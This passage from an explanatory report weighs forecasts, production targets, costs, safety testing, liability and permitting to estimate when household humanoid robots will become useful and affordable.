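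McKinsey makes a similar argument about workplaces, where it expects humanoids to spread only once they can work safely without fences, run for a full shift, are more dexterous and cost much less. It estimates that prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 and that humanoids would need to cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labour. It warns that homes may need even lower prices.

### What forecasters expect

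One of the most optimistic estimates comes from Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he called five years "a good median" for a robot that could run a household by itself. That is a high standard, because the robot would carry on for six months or a year after the owner told it when to make dinner and which day to do the laundry.

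The number deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because Levine first said only that it would take less than ten years and gave a narrower estimate after Patel kept asking. Levine also has a company to promote. But a shorter-term forecast from the same interview has held up. Levine hoped that a robot would be doing a useful job for real customers within one or two years, and Weave's robots now use Physical Intelligence's software to fold clothes for laundromat customers.

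Levine expects home robots to spread faster than self-driving cars did because their mistakes usually do less harm. A child can learn to wash dishes without an adult ready to grab the plate, and a robot that folds a shirt badly can detect the mistake, correct it and learn from it. The argument works well for laundry and tidying but is weaker for a heavy robot working near a toddler.

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, told KQED in August 2026 that humanoids were at least ten years from doing practical tasks. That already looks too pessimistic for folding, but it is plausible for the work of a whole house. His main reason is the shortage of training data. The largest humanoid dataset would need to grow 100,000-fold to match those used for language models, which would take about 17 years if it doubled every year and five if it grew tenfold every year. But robots may need far less data than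 that, since the first eighth of Sunday's data brought most of the improvement in folding.

Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be on sale before 2030, or affordable before 2035. He reviewed those dates in August 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and now thinks they may be too early because nobody has shown a robot that can do this, even in a laboratory. Figure's test the following month is some evidence against his view, although its robot failed at nearly half of the tasks.

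Brooks's record is good but easier to achieve than it looks. A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is wrong only if it happens before then, so the forecast is right even if the thing never happens. Brooks also grades the predictions personally, and in August marked two for 2028 as correct 18 months early.

In a newer, bolder forecast, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of humanoids in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism. Both predictions could prove true without delaying the middle scenario much, because a wheeled robot with grippers doesn't need legs or human-like hands.

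Bank forecasts estimate sales, so they are weak evidence of whether a household benefits. Goldman Sachs expects a $38 billion humanoid market by 2035, according to Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*. At $20,000 each, that would be 1.9 million robots a year. In the middle scenario, makers build almost seven times as many in 2035, so if Goldman's figure is right, the average household would probably wait longer than in that scenario.

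| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Earliest or median date | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | September 2025 | 2030 (median), for a robot that runs a house | Fast |
| Holson | 2026 | At least six years, so 2032 or later | Middle |
| Goldberg | August 2026 | At least ten years, so 2036 or later | Between middle and slow |
| Brooks | 2018, reviewed August 2026 | 2030 for an expensive product, 2035 for an affordable one, both at the earliest | Middle or slower |

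### Makers' targets

Deliveries of home robots have lagged behind makers' factory announcements. 1X promised to ship the first NEOs in 2026, but no customer delivery had been confirmed by the end of November. In April it set a target of making more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, ten times the capacity it then claimed. Meeting that target would require doubling capacity every six months.

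Tesla's plan is more extreme. Owens reports that most of a production line for 1 million Optimus robots a year is in place, and that Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Yet the first customer deliveries have slipped to late 2027, according to Lambert. Even if the line is ready, Tesla may have trouble getting enough parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world's current output of precision gears could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. Tesla designs its own gears, but Tesla or a supplier still has to build the factories that make them.

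Total shipments have grown faster than forecasters expected, so it would be wrong to dismiss every production target. But shipments count robots sold, including many that do no work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotic-hand company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies.

### Could faster AI progress bring both dates forward?

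The argument for a much faster change starts from AI that can do any remote job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since jobs like animation and mechanical engineering already require an understanding of space and movement. Operators have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the machines lacked only cheap control, which AI would supply.

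Robots could then help make more robots. A new factory today needs workers, but an automated economy could build robots to staff its factories and put most of its output into further growth. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate that such an economy could double its output roughly every year with 2017 technology, or in somewhat less than two years after allowing for construction delays. Starting from today's economy, robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, also predicts that robots will become very cheap once production grows far enough.

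Better AI could also help makers learn more from every robot they build. If they suddenly learned ten times as much, that would have the same effect as about 3.3 doublings of production. If this happened now, the middle scenario would reach its $13,300 price in late 2031 instead of early 2035. This would be a one-time gain, and each further 15% cut would again require total production to double.

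But families might not benefit first. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. It replaces about $263,000 of labour a year, whereas a robot that saves a high-income household seven hours a week is worth about $12,000 a year. Factories would outbid households for scarce robots, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. A sudden breakthrough could therefore produce a very capable home robot that few families could afford for several years.

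The calculation also depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder acknowledges that current systems are not close to it, and treats a few years of slow adoption as unimportant compared with whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the whole economy, but a few years matter much more to someone deciding whether to buy a robot.

### Factories, data and safety tests

Denain and Rivière studied how quickly ordinary managers and workers could expand robot production, excluding robots that build robots. Humanoid output has doubled about every six months. If that continued, there would be roughly 75 million robots by 2031. They consider the trend anomalous because production started near zero and most buyers didn't need the robots to do useful work. In wartime and similar emergencies, yearly production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before.

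Building a factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, though a company could convert an American car plant in six to ten months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The fast scenario has about 2.7 million built in 2030, which is within the lower range.

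Even the higher range wouldn't make robots cheap immediately. If total production reached 10 million by the end of 2030, a robot that costs $50,000 today would cost about $14,400 at a 15% learning rate and $9,100 at 20%. In the middle scenario, robots would reach the average household's price about four years earlier, but the household would still need software that worked.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. To show with 95% confidence that its robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about 3 million hours without such an injury. A thousand robots that each ran 1,870 hours a year would take about 19 months to reach that total, and a hundred would take 16 years. The standard isn't too strict, because a million homes with robots that only just met it would have about 1,870 serious injuries a year. Simulation can find many faults, but it can't fully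 replace testing in homes, since people and pets do things that nobody thought to simulate.

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that hardware typically takes decades to go from a sound product to mass use. In 1987 Brooks saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

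Binder points out that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, but they already owned the phones and computers it ran on. Its adoption is therefore better evidence about software than about a machine that has to be built, delivered and repaired. A home robot is somewhere between the two, because it is such a machine, but a software update could improve every robot already sold on the same day.

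### Who gets useful robots first?

Hourly visits have come first because the customer risks only the price of a visit, while the company keeps the robot, supplies the operator and collects the data. Tau's pilot is open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News. But visits may not remain a large market. A visit with an operator and a van costs more than a cleaner, and Tau is already considering other physically demanding jobs, such as removing mould, according to Newsroom America. If customers pay more for those jobs than for mopping, companies will probably use robots that can do both for the better-paid work.

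Wealthy households are the most likely first owners. They can afford a robot years before the average family can, and they often have more housework for it to do. Many will buy one before it makes financial sense, as some people with deposits on NEO presumably intend to. In the middle scenario, a robot pays for itself in a wealthy household about two years before it does in an average one.

Care homes could come next, or even before wealthy households, if the robots do laundry and cleaning instead of handling residents. Staff would be nearby when a robot got stuck. If a $50,000 robot ran 16 hours a day for five years at a quarter of human speed, with 90% of its work acceptable, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $14, less than the $16.78 that laundry workers earn. But if such heavy use wore the robot out in three years, the cost would rise to about $19.

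Robots will take much longer to help people wash, use the toilet or get out of bed. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would do several of these jobs before 2028, and now expects it to happen much later than that because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one. Mistakes are also more dangerous than when handling laundry, because a person who is dropped may break a hip.

Ordinary homes reach break-even last, mainly because of price. A second-hand market could help them reach it sooner. If wealthy owners replaced their robots every three years, an average family might buy a used one for half the original price, although the family would get fewer years of use from it.

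### Injuries, liability and permits

A serious injury could change this order quickly. Robots of the same model often run the same software, so a fault that injures a child in one home could exist in every home with that model. The maker might have to stop all of them until it found the cause. Waymo, for example, stopped its cars from using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. In the middle scenario, a two-year suspension would move the high-income household's break-even date from 2033 to 2035.

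The delay matters more than the cost of compensation. If one robot in a thousand caused a $1 million injury each year, insurers would have to charge at least $1,000 a year per robot, or about $2.75 for each hour saved. Regulators would almost certainly respond to such an appalling safety record before the premiums deterred buyers.

Insurers and makers could also impose conditions that make a slow robot uneconomic. If they allowed it to run only four hours each weekday, for instance while an adult was at home, it would need a speed ratio of about 0.48 instead of 0.24. In the middle scenario, reaching that speed would take another five years, and the high-income household would break even around 2037. Running the robot in an empty house would avoid most injuries, but nobody would be there to notice a battery fire. A firefighters' union representative in San Mateo County has warned that humanoids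 could add to such fires, KQED reports.

ISO 25785-1, an international standard for humanoids, is still unfinished. It will cover falls, predictable behaviour and safe contact with people, and McKinsey expects uncertainty to hold back widespread use until it is ready. The EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect in 2027 and should give makers a clearer way to certify their robots there. Clear rules could speed up adoption even if they are strict, because makers would know what to test and insurers would know what they were covering.

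Local permits should have a smaller effect. San Mateo County has proposed permits to track where companies use humanoids and what risks they bring, and would spend the fees on fighting battery fires. A $1,000 annual fee would add only $1 an hour for a robot that worked 1,000 hours a year. Different rules in every county would burden a cleaning service more than the fee.

Holson told Scientific American that the general plan seems to be to make humanoids so useful that society accepts some danger and gives them their own safety class, as it has done with cars and bicycles. That could work, but people accepted cars because nothing else could take them so far so quickly. A household robot has to compete with human cleaners, who pose little physical danger.
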